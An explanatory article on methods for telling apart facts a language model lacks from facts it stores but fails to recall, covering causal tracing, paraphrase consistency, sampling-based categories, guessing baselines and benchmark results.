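# Testing whether a language model stores a fact it failed to state

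## What it means to store a fact without stating it

A large language model is a program that continues text. When it answers a factual question without a search tool, it can draw only on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. If the answer is wrong, the weights may lack the fact, or they may hold it and the model may have failed to produce it. Researchers have built many tests to tell these two failures apart, but the tests can give different results for the same fact, in part because their designers mean different things by "storing" a fact.

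*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model answers "The Smiths". Its training text may never have mentioned the gig, or may have mentioned it too rarely to leave a trace. That would be missing knowledge, which some authors call an encoding failure. But if the same model answers "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis first played, its weights hold something about the gig, and the error is a recall failure. Both errors count the same in an accuracy score, but they have different remedies. Missing knowledge calls for a larger model or broader training data, while Calderon and colleagues expect recall failures to respond to the later stages of training, which often improve how a model uses what it already stores.

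Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The answer to the Boardwalk question is the object of (the Boardwalk, band whose first gig it hosted, Oasis), and the answer to the question about Oasis is the object of (Oasis, venue of first gig, the Boardwalk). Both triples describe the same event, but models often complete one and fail on the other, which researchers call the reversal curse.

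### From question to answer

A model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model behind much of the early work. Every layer adds two things to each vector:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the internal vector of token i after layer l. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, but only earlier ones, and m comes from the MLP, a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. The vector at "club" can therefore take information about gigs from the prompt in "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?", but not in "The Boardwalk club hosted the first gig of", where "gig" comes after "club".

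After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives "The" 40% and "Oasis" 30% as the first token, and the most likely continuation after "The" is "Smiths", at 50%. Greedy decoding then produces "The Smiths", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, although "Oasis" has a probability of 30%. Sampling can produce almost any answer if enough draws are made. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws. Whether a model "can state" a fact therefore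 depends on the decoding rule and the number of tries.

### Attributes gather at the subject's last token

Several of the tests involve looking inside the model, and they rely on an account of how models recall facts that dates from 2022 and 2023. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but put back a single clean vector from the first run, a technique called patching. Putting back the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name restored 8.7 points. Putting back only the MLP's contribution at that token restored up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6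 for attention's. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the subject representation contains, meaning the vector at the subject's last token at a given layer. They turned it into a ranking of the vocabulary, using the same step that produces the model's predictions, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost half. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". Zeroing the output of the early MLPs reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. In their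 account, the early layers add many attributes to the representation at the subject's last token, information about the relation moves to the final token, and attention there extracts the attribute that answers the question.

At the point of extraction, however, the right answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the enriched subject vector's ranking of tokens. In 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the parameters of an attention head already mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Part of the fact may therefore be stored in the attention heads that read the vector, so the vector need not contain it.

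Later work has largely agreed with the original account about where recall happens, but disputed the rest. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. The GPT and LLaMA families fit the original account, but in the Qwen family the early attention layers mattered more than the MLPs. The evidence for this difference is mixed, since severing those attention layers barely reduced the effect, and the difference reappeared only with a blunter method that zeroes whole modules. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the MLP site at the subject's last token in all four of its models, including a Qwen model, where early attention is a secondary contributor. For facts that change with time, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes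 two parallel routes to the answer, and most queries use both. One runs through the subject's last token. On the other, the date passes straight from the prompt to the final token, where the MLPs turn it into a preference for the right object.

None of this shows where in the weights a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then tried to overwrite each one at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that only to 94.8%. Tracing identifies the vectors that carry a fact during a run, so the word "locating" overstates the finding.

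The early studies also looked only at correct answers and assumed the model had recalled them. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL completions that those studies relied on. They judged 510 likely to rest on shortcuts and 365 unlikely to be memorised because so few people look up their subjects, though the two groups can overlap. In cases of exact recall that Saynova and colleagues isolated themselves, the middle-layer MLPs still played the role that the early studies had reported. For guesses and shortcuts, late MLPs at the end of the prompt mattered more.

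### Five senses of storing

"The model stores the fact" can mean any of the following.

1. Stating: under at least one wording of the question, and with no help, the model produces the answer.
2. Stating with help: the model produces the answer once the tester supplies something extra, such as a surrounding passage, the first token of the answer or time to reason.
3. Recognition: the model picks the answer out of several candidates, or accepts it and rejects wrong ones.
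4. Readability: someone with access to the model's internal vectors can read the object out of the subject representation.
5. Presence: the weights hold the fact in some form, so that some fair test could get it out. Missing knowledge is the denial of this.

A model that states a fact without help also counts as stating it with help, if no help is treated as the smallest amount of help. Some aids, such as a misleading passage, can still make the model do worse. Each of the first four senses implies presence, provided that the answer came from the weights and not from luck, the tester's hint or the tool that reads the vectors. Otherwise the test gives a false positive, wrongly indicating that the model stores the fact. Much of the dispute over particular tests is about whether the answer came from the weights.

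Presence implies none of the other four. The weights may hold a fact that the model produces only in response to a wording nobody has tried. One success on a fair test therefore shows that the fact is there, but repeated failures could always be false negatives, where the weights hold the fact and the tests miss it. The conclusion that a fact is missing is always a conjecture, though often a very good one.

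A model can state a fact that the subject representation does not contain, because an attention head or a route that bypasses the subject supplies it. The subject representation can also hold an attribute that the model never extracts. What a tool finds can also depend on which entity is the subject. If the weights store the gig only as a fact about Oasis, a tool may find the Boardwalk in the vector for "Oasis" but nothing about Oasis in the vector for "Boardwalk club".

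Recognition without stating has the best experimental support. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts that the models could not have seen before, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. In every model family, the models learned to judge a proposed answer before they learned to produce one, and for a while they judged answers well above chance but could produce almost no correct ones. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and levelled off. The models were told to reason before answering, so the result mixes recognition with one of the forms of help.

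The same experiments show how weak recognition can be. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that a fact had a new answer, the models switched to stating the new one but went on accepting the old one as well. To accept an answer is to treat it as associated with the question, and two rival answers can both pass. A fair score has to reward rejection too. With right and wrong candidates in equal numbers, the score is

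½ × P(accept the right answer) + ½ × P(reject a wrong one)

A model that accepts everything scores 50%, which is chance. A model in this double state also scores 50% if the wrong candidate is always the superseded answer. The score depends a good deal on the choice of wrong candidates. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

Calderon and colleagues found the same split in existing models tested on real facts. Nearly all of their 13 models did worse on reversed questions, such as the Boardwalk question, than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When the models could choose from options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme split. For 9% of its questions, a classifier that reads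 the model's internal vectors scored the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. The model's chance of producing it in any one sample was therefore almost certainly below 1%. The condition on presence applies here too, because the classifier may have learned to supply the answer rather than found it in the vectors.

The definitions don't guarantee that a model that can state a fact can also recognize it, because the two tasks use different prompts. This is the implication people are most tempted to assume, and it held in the runs of Davidson and colleagues, where recognition came first.

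### Guess, inference and recall

A language model can give a right answer without recalling it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) lists the guesses of BERT-large, an early model that fills in blanks, for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. The log-probabilities convert to about 17% each for Rome and Florence, 15% for Naples, and 8 to 9% each for Milan and Bologna. The model clearly associates the name with Italy. If Florence had scored slightly higher than Rome, a test of the top answer would have credited BERT-large with knowing the birthplace, when it was in effect guessing among Italian cities.

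Philosophers have long asked what separates such a hit from knowledge, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five of their answers into conditions on a language model. Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is true belief. For a model, this means having high confidence in a true statement relative to the alternatives, believing whatever follows from it, and believing nothing that contradicts it. On the view the paper takes from Robert Nozick, the belief must also be justified. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic, which the paper translates into a requirement that the statement be in a "knowledge bank" inside the model. Linda Zagzebski requires that the believer reach the truth by aiming at it. For J. L. Austin, a known statement is one that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

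Conti's birthplace fails Sartwell's condition, because a near tie is not a belief, and it fails Nozick's too. Testers run a practical version of the same check by asking again. Saynova and colleagues treat an answer as confident if it appears among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question, and as guesswork otherwise. Repetition removes scattered guesses but not consistent ones. If a tester asks a four-option question eight times and requires more than half the answers to be right, a model that picks at random each time passes about 3% of the time, while a model that settles on one option for no good reason and sticks to it passes 25% of the time. It is more reliable to ask only questions with a large set of possible answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did when they restricted their questions to spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

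Inference from the subject's name is harder to catch, because it produces confident and stable answers. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking. Poerner and colleagues then deleted the questions whose answer appears inside the subject's name ("Apple" in "Apple Watch") and those where a person's first or last name alone was enough for BERT to infer the answer. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

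Here the choice of definition changes the verdict. On Sartwell's definition, the model knows that Marais spoke French, since it is confident of this, the statement is true, and its other beliefs about him may all fit. On Zagzebski's, it does not know, since the answer is right only because this particular name happens to match the man. Zagzebski's definition is the better one for asking whether the weights store the triple. However, a model may associate "Jean" with French and also store the fact about Marais, and the filter removes such cases along with those where the model has only the shortcut. Questions that fail the filter therefore don't show whether the model stores the fact, and counting them as missing knowledge could produce false negatives.

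An answer can also follow from other facts that the weights hold. A model with no trace of the gig may still store that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester and that Oasis is the most famous band to come out of that city while the club was open. It can then reach Oasis in a few lines of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues bar reasoning from their test of whether a model encodes a fact, because a correct answer could otherwise come from several steps of inference or from an educated guess. Under Nozick's definition, Fierro and colleagues accept written reasoning as one possible justification, so the derived answer has a better claim to be knowledge than one the model recalls but cannot support. Both approaches are reasonable, but they address different questions, and only the stricter approach of Calderon and colleagues is about storage.

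Sartwell's demand for coherence can also rule out knowledge of a fact that a model states readily. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By Sartwell's definition, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. By Nozick's definition it does, because it could give a sound explanation, and by Austin's it does because the rule that mammals do not lay eggs is wrong only in rare cases. Every test of storage would count the fact as present.

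A survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, by Fierro and colleagues suggests that few would call storage knowledge. The "knowledge bank" definition, which is closest to the idea of facts in the weights, drew the most disagreement, from 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. Zagzebski's definition drew the most agreement, from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. A test that finds a fact in the weights should therefore not be taken to show that the model knows it in the sense most philosophers would accept.

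Some answers are true but less specific than the fact being tested. If a model gives "Italy" as Conti's birthplace, it has stated a true triple, (Conti, born in, Italy), but not the one in question. Someone born in Italy need not have been born in Florence, so the answer is no evidence that the weights store Florence. It is no evidence against it either, since the model may have chosen a vaguer reply. Calderon and colleagues grade such replies "partially" and leave them out of the score, which is the number of correct responses divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Oddly, a model that answers "Italy" seven times and "Florence" once therefore scores 1 out of 1 and passes. They report that partial and ungradable responses together make up less than 5% of the total, and that counting them in other ways changes the results very little, so this matters more for verdicts on single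 facts than for averages over thousands.

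## Asking the same question in other words

The most direct way to check a wrong answer is to ask again. A tester asks the model about one fact many times, keeping the meaning of the question the same, then grades every reply and classifies the fact by the pattern of right and wrong answers. The tester can reword the question, change the "shots", or draw more samples from the same prompt. Shots are example questions about other facts, with answers, that come before the real question and show the model what form of reply to give. A 4-shot prompt has four of them.

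### One wording gives only a lower bound

The early paper *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* used a single hand-written template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and counted a fact as known if the model filled the blank correctly. Other templates worked better for some relations and worse for others, so the paper treats its scores as a lower bound on what the models know. To raise that bound, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, gathered alternative prompts by mining text and paraphrasing, then combined the answers. They noted that a model may fail on "Obama is a ___ by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a ___". Accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 31.1% to 39.6%, so roughly one fact in twelve had looked missing under the first prompt but was recovered with better prompting.

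The lower-bound argument assumes that correct answers come from stored facts. A better prompt can also improve a model's guesses, for instance by showing that the blank calls for a profession, and a prompt optimised by an algorithm may supply part of the answer. A higher score therefore raises the lower bound only if the model's guessing has not improved too.

### Agreement between wordings

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built a set of paraphrases called ParaRel to measure how much the wording matters. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, almost nine per relation. For example, the patterns for one relation produce both "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They tested BERT and related models, which fill in blanks. They restricted the answers to objects that occur in the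 data for the relation, because a model might otherwise complete the sentence with a word like "tv".

For a fact with n wordings, they compare the answers to every pair of wordings:

consistency = (pairs of wordings that get the same answer) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Nine wordings make 36 pairs, and consistency is the share of pairs that agree. If seven wordings produce one answer and the other two produce another, 21 + 1 = 22 pairs agree, and the consistency is 61.1%. BERT-large, the most consistent model in the study, had the same average. Its consistency varied widely by relation, from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners. Even when two wordings had the same grammatical structure and vocabulary, and differed only in things like tense or word order, the model's answers matched just 78.7% of the time.

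The measure makes sense only for relations with one correct object. Greece borders several countries, so a model can answer Albania to one wording and Bulgaria to another without being inconsistent. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which reworked ParaRel, kept the limit to single-object relations and the restricted list of answers.

Consistency also doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so Elazar and colleagues report accuracy separately. BERT-large gave the right object for 48.1% of facts under the original template, for 65.7% under at least one wording, and for 29.5% under all of them. So for more than a third of the facts, the result depends on whether the tester requires a right answer under one wording or under all of them. In one of the paper's examples, the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly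 completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "is native to" with Madagascar and "is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg.

Elazar and colleagues take the remaining 34.3% as evidence that the model lacks a large part of the benchmark's facts. That is probably correct for many of those facts, since the model had an average of almost nine attempts at each and a short list of candidates. Still, they looked only at the top answer for each wording and gave the model no examples.

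A training experiment in the same paper suggests that some of the inconsistent answers were recall failures. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT model to give matching answers to paraphrases, using facts from only three relations. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The training included no facts from those relations, so the gain must have come from facts the model already stored or from more consistent guessing.

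Wording can also matter in newer models, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and accuracy fell by about 12 to 13% in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It reports the same sensitivity in frontier models.

### Sorting facts by the pattern of answers

Pairwise agreement describes a model's behaviour on average. To classify single facts, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised SliCK, which they describe in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They wanted to know which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, already had before further training. They kept the wording of each question fixed and varied the examples, using ten 4-shot prompts made of questions about the same relation. For each prompt they took one greedy answer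 and 16 samples, for a total of 170 answers per fact. They then used the pattern of answers to put each fact in one of four categories.

| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
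| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Gekhman and colleagues checked the scheme by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of questions and answers) and testing it on facts about other subjects. The best scores across all training mixtures were 98.7% on HighlyKnown facts, 69.9% on MaybeKnown, 17.2% on WeaklyKnown and 3.2% on Unknown. The Unknown category was less reliable with fewer than ten example sets, because the fine-tuned model got more of the facts in it right.

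The categories clearly predict how the model will do on questions of the same kind. They are weaker evidence about storage, because the fine-tuned model was also asked plain questions, without the context in which it might have encountered the fact. The Benedict question is also ambiguous, since several places in the United States have that name, so 170 wrong replies prove little about what the weights store about the Benedict in Hubbard County.

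In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) look for errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge. They use a two-step version of the sorting that needs less computation.

1. Put the question to the model after three correctly answered examples, and take one greedy answer and five samples. If all six contain the right answer, the fact counts as known. If none does, the model lacks it. Simhi and colleagues set aside everything in between, which came to about 5% of questions in a trial run.
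2. Ask the known questions again under an altered prompt. A wrong greedy answer now counts as an error despite knowledge.

They tried four alterations to the prompt on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The mildest was an instruction to answer accurately. In the next, an invented character asked for help. The third told a story, with typos, about a weak student who needs only half marks. The harshest put three questions with wrong answers before the real one. The models then got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong. Even the instruction to answer accurately made them miss 4% to 12%. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this instruction it named the Arctic fox.

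Simhi and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, and at most 3.2% of those on facts they had classed as missing. Their classification therefore predicts which errors a better prompt can fix. But part of the difference comes from how they chose the facts. The model had already answered correctly six times on each known fact under a plain prompt, so any change that makes the prompt more like the plain one should help.

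Getting six right answers out of six is also easier than it seems. Like Gekhman and colleagues, Simhi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and then rescales. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 60%, and four other tokens have 10% each. After squaring, the right answer has 0.36 out of a total of 0.40, or 90%. The greedy answer is then always right, and all five samples are right 59% of the time, so the fact will usually count as known even though the model is far from certain of it.

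Simhi and colleagues checked their settings by changing the examples, the temperature, the number of samples and the length of the replies. The resulting labels agreed for 92 to 94% of questions on average, with the lowest agreement, about 80%, when they dropped the examples. This shows that the labels are stable, but not that they are right, because every setting used the same wording of the question and the model would repeat a confident guess under all of them.

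### Some wording or every wording

A tester who asks the same question in ten ways must decide how many answers have to be right. Calderon and colleagues say a model encodes a fact if it succeeds on at least one task that resembles the text it learned from, and knows the fact if it correctly answers all four questions about it, two of which are reversed. They reason that one success is enough to show that the fact is encoded, while reliable knowledge should not depend on phrasing.

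The reasoning about "some" holds only if the success was not a guess. Suppose a model has no trace of a fact, but each guess independently has a 20% chance of being right. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the chance of six or more is about 0.6%. Stricter rules can miss facts that the weights hold but the model states only under some wordings. The table gives the chance that a fact counts as stored under three rules.

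| Rule, with ten attempts | Not stored, guess right 20% of the time | Stored, stated 30% of the time | Stored, stated 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right | 89% | 97% | almost 100% |
| Six or more right | 0.6% | 5% | 97% |
| All ten right | 0.00001% | 0.0006% | 11% |

Suppose the weights hold 300 of 1,000 facts, and the model states those 300 facts 80% of the time and guesses at the other 700. The loosest rule counts about 925 facts as stored, of which 625 are false positives. The majority rule counts about 295, with four or five false positives, so it is by far the best of the three rules for facts like these. But it misses 95% of the stored facts that the model states only 30% of the time, which are the most important ones to find when looking for recall failures.

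The loose rule becomes less reliable with more attempts. At 160 samples, a guess that is right just 1% of the time has an 80% chance of being right at least once, which is enough to move a fact from Unknown to WeaklyKnown in SliCK. A WeaklyKnown fact may therefore be a faint memory or a lucky guess, and we can't tell which from the pattern of answers. The Unknown category is safer from this error, because even guessing produced no correct answer.

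### Guesses that repeat

The arithmetic above treats every attempt as an independent guess. But a model's guesses depend on things that stay the same across attempts, such as the relation, the subject's name and the most common answers in the training text. A model that repeats the same guess every time will pass even the strictest rule if that guess happens to be right.

Results on ParaRel give an idea of how often guesses repeat. Among facts that BERT-large got wrong under every wording, two wordings still produced the same wrong answer 48.1% of the time. Elazar and colleagues also scored a baseline that always gives the most common object for the relation, whatever the subject. It is perfectly consistent and gets 23.1% of facts right. BERT-large got 29.5% of facts right in every wording, only 6.4 points more. The two may be right about different facts, but a tester who saw only the 29.5%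 would not know how much of that score a constant answer could earn.

The SliCK results also vary by relation. Only 5% of the facts were Unknown for "Which country is [E] located in?", compared with 53% for "Where was [E] born?". The model may well have stored more about countries than about birthplaces, but countries are also easier to guess, because there are far fewer countries than towns and a place's name often reveals its country. For "What type of music does [E] play?", 3% of facts were HighlyKnown and 71% fell in the two middle categories. We would expect this pattern from a model that picks among the common genres it knows and is occasionally right.

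So a fair test needs to measure what the model would output even if it hadn't stored the fact. One baseline scores the most common answer on the same facts with the same rule. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* used a baseline of this kind, ranking words by how often they appear as objects of the relation in the test data. This baseline shows how much of an average score a constant answer could earn, but not whether the model guessed a particular correct answer.

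A closer test of the single fact is to ask about other people in the same wordings and count how often the original answer comes up. To test Adriaan Pauw's birthplace, the others should be Dutch people of his period who were born elsewhere. If the model answers "Amsterdam" as often for them as for Pauw, its right answers about Pauw are no evidence that the weights hold his birthplace. Subjects picked at random would control only for the most common answers. Subjects with similar names also control for guesses based on the name, such as BERT's answer that the native language of a French actor with an Italian-sounding name was Italian.

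The swap can produce false negatives. A model may have stored Pauw's birthplace and also answer "Amsterdam" for any Dutch name. The two rates then match, and the correct verdict is "undecided", which a tester can easily misreport as "missing". Testers can avoid this problem by filtering out facts whose objects are easy to guess, as Calderon and colleagues did.

### Right answers in the wrong form

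A grader can also reject a correct reply. Many tests use exact match, which accepts a reply only if it matches the reference answer, ignoring details such as capital letters. When Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 replies that exact match had rejected, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. This 10% error rate among rejected replies has little effect on an average, but it matters more when a fact counts as Unknown only after 170 rejections, because accepting one of those replies would have moved the fact to another category.

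Fine-tuning can make the problem far worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained models on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and then tested them on general trivia. Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score on TriviaQA dropped from 65.0% to 44.0%, although its scores on general multiple-choice questions barely changed. Such a drop is usually taken to mean that the new training erased old facts.

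Chen and colleagues then examined 300 trivia questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had got wrong. In 77.3% of them, the error was in the answer's format or length. An independent language model agreed with 97.3% of these error classifications. In one example, the reply starts with the right word but continues into an unrequested explanation. The training data is a likely cause, since its sample answers give the correct option followed by an explanation. When Chen and colleagues put four example questions before each real one, the fine-tuned model answered 90.0% of the 300 correctly.

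About 232 of the 300 errors were faults of form, and the examples recovered 270. At least 38 of the recovered questions must have come from the 68 or so that had failed in some other way, mostly by naming the wrong thing, refusing, or giving a correct reply that exact match rejected. Some of the wrong answers were therefore probably recall failures. The 300 questions overstate how much a prompt can recover in general, because Chen and colleagues chose questions the model had answered correctly before, and because a few answers will flip between right and wrong by chance.

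After the medical training, Qwen2.5-3B's exact match score on TriviaQA fell from 30.6% to 1.0%, while its F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words, fell from 39.1% to 13.6%. A tester who relied on exact match would conclude that the model had lost nearly all its trivia facts, but many of its replies still contained part of the right answer.

This matters for any study that uses questions to track how training affects stored facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts facts with SliCK, sets aside some of the HighlyKnown ones, and treats lower accuracy on them after fine-tuning as forgetting. That inference is sound only if the form of the replies has stayed the same. This is more likely there than in the medical case, because the fine-tuning, like the test, used short questions and answers.

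Examples in the prompt are an easy way to set the form of a model's answer, but they can also help it guess. The SliCK prompt for the question "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" first lists a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician. This shows that the answer should be a short job title, which narrows the possible answers even for a model that has stored nothing about Konopka, a geneticist. Grading replies by meaning, as Calderon and colleagues do with a second language model, avoids this problem, but the results then depend on the judge model.

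### The same wrong answer every time

Some models give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question. When asked who developed Yahoo! Messenger, BERT-large answered Microsoft to all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list, even though the product's name contains the right answer. The repetition rules out a single awkward phrasing as the cause of the error.

A model that names Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger however the question is worded does not necessarily believe this, and even if it does, it may also store the correct answer. It may hold a false link between Microsoft and this product, or it may give Microsoft as its default for any software. Asking about other messaging programs distinguishes the two. If the model also answers Microsoft for those, the answer is a default, and the weights may hold nothing about who made Yahoo! Messenger. If it answers Microsoft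 only for Yahoo! Messenger, the weights probably hold a specific false link, perhaps because the training text contained it.

A model can store the true answer alongside a false one. SliCK labels a fact WeaklyKnown when the model gets it wrong in all ten greedy answers but right in at least one sampled answer. For example, the model repeatedly gave Scott McGrew's occupation as film director or actor, but sometimes gave the correct answer, journalist. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer, the models stated only that answer but still accepted the old one. Asking the question in other words will often produce the model's most likely answer again, so a second stored answer can stay hidden.

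Consistent answers are some evidence that a model knows a fact. BERT-large's answers agreed 65.2% of the time when at least one wording had produced the right object, and 48.1% of the time when none had. This gap is too small to classify single facts, and part of it is automatic, because a model that is right under several wordings gives the same answer to each of them. Training can also raise agreement without adding knowledge. When Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT model for agreement alone, without the fill-in-the-blank training that had accompanied it, consistency on the test relations reached 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

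## Giving the model context, a first token or time to think

A tester can give the model more help than a reworded question does by putting a passage before the question, letting the model write out its reasoning, or supplying the first token of the answer. These aids don't change the weights, so they can't add a fact to them. But a right answer that appears only with help has three possible explanations. The weights may hold the fact, and the aid made it easier to retrieve. The model may have inferred the answer from other facts it stores. Or the aid may have given away enough of the answer for the model to guess it.

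### The passage that contained the fact

Calderon and colleagues assume that a model is most likely to reproduce a fact in the kind of text it learned the fact from. They took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when assembling training text, and gave each model the opening of an article up to the point where the answer appears. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the model reads that the band formed in Glasgow in 1985 and that three named former members of Friends Again founded it "along with bassist". It then has to supply "Bobby Paterson". A second task uses the same passage but ends by asking for the bassist's name, because a model trained to chat may continue a text sensibly without stating the fact.

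The model does each task eight times with thinking turned off, and a second language model grades the replies. A task counts as passed if more than half of the gradable replies are right. A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two passage tasks. It is *known* if the model passes all four questions that come without the passage. Two of these are direct ("Who was the bassist…?") and two are reversed ("Which band…?"), and each direction comes in one wording close to the article's and one more natural wording. The model answers these four questions once with thinking off and once with it on, which gives five profiles:

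| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | any result |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each, consisting of the two passage tasks, the four plain questions and a multiple-choice version of each plain question. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, built it from 10,000 article summaries. It chose answers that are the only correct way to continue the preceding text but can't be inferred from it. For example, after a sentence placing the airline Airlink in Johannesburg, "South Africa" does not qualify, because anyone could infer it without having heard of Airlink. The model also used web search to discard questions with more than one right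 answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the replies too, and was one of the 13 models in the study. A second grader built on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 replies, so the choice of grader probably matters little.

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the 13 models, leaving out the few facts that could not be graded.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
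|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro encodes 98% of the facts, GPT-5 95% and GPT-5.2 92%. Yet without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro fails at least one plain question on 26% of the facts it encodes or could encode, and GPT-5 does so on 34%. Recall failures make up 72% of the facts that GPT-5.2 cannot state even with thinking, and 87% of those that Gemini-3-Pro cannot. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models in the study usually fail because they cannot recall a fact, and seldom because they don't encode it.

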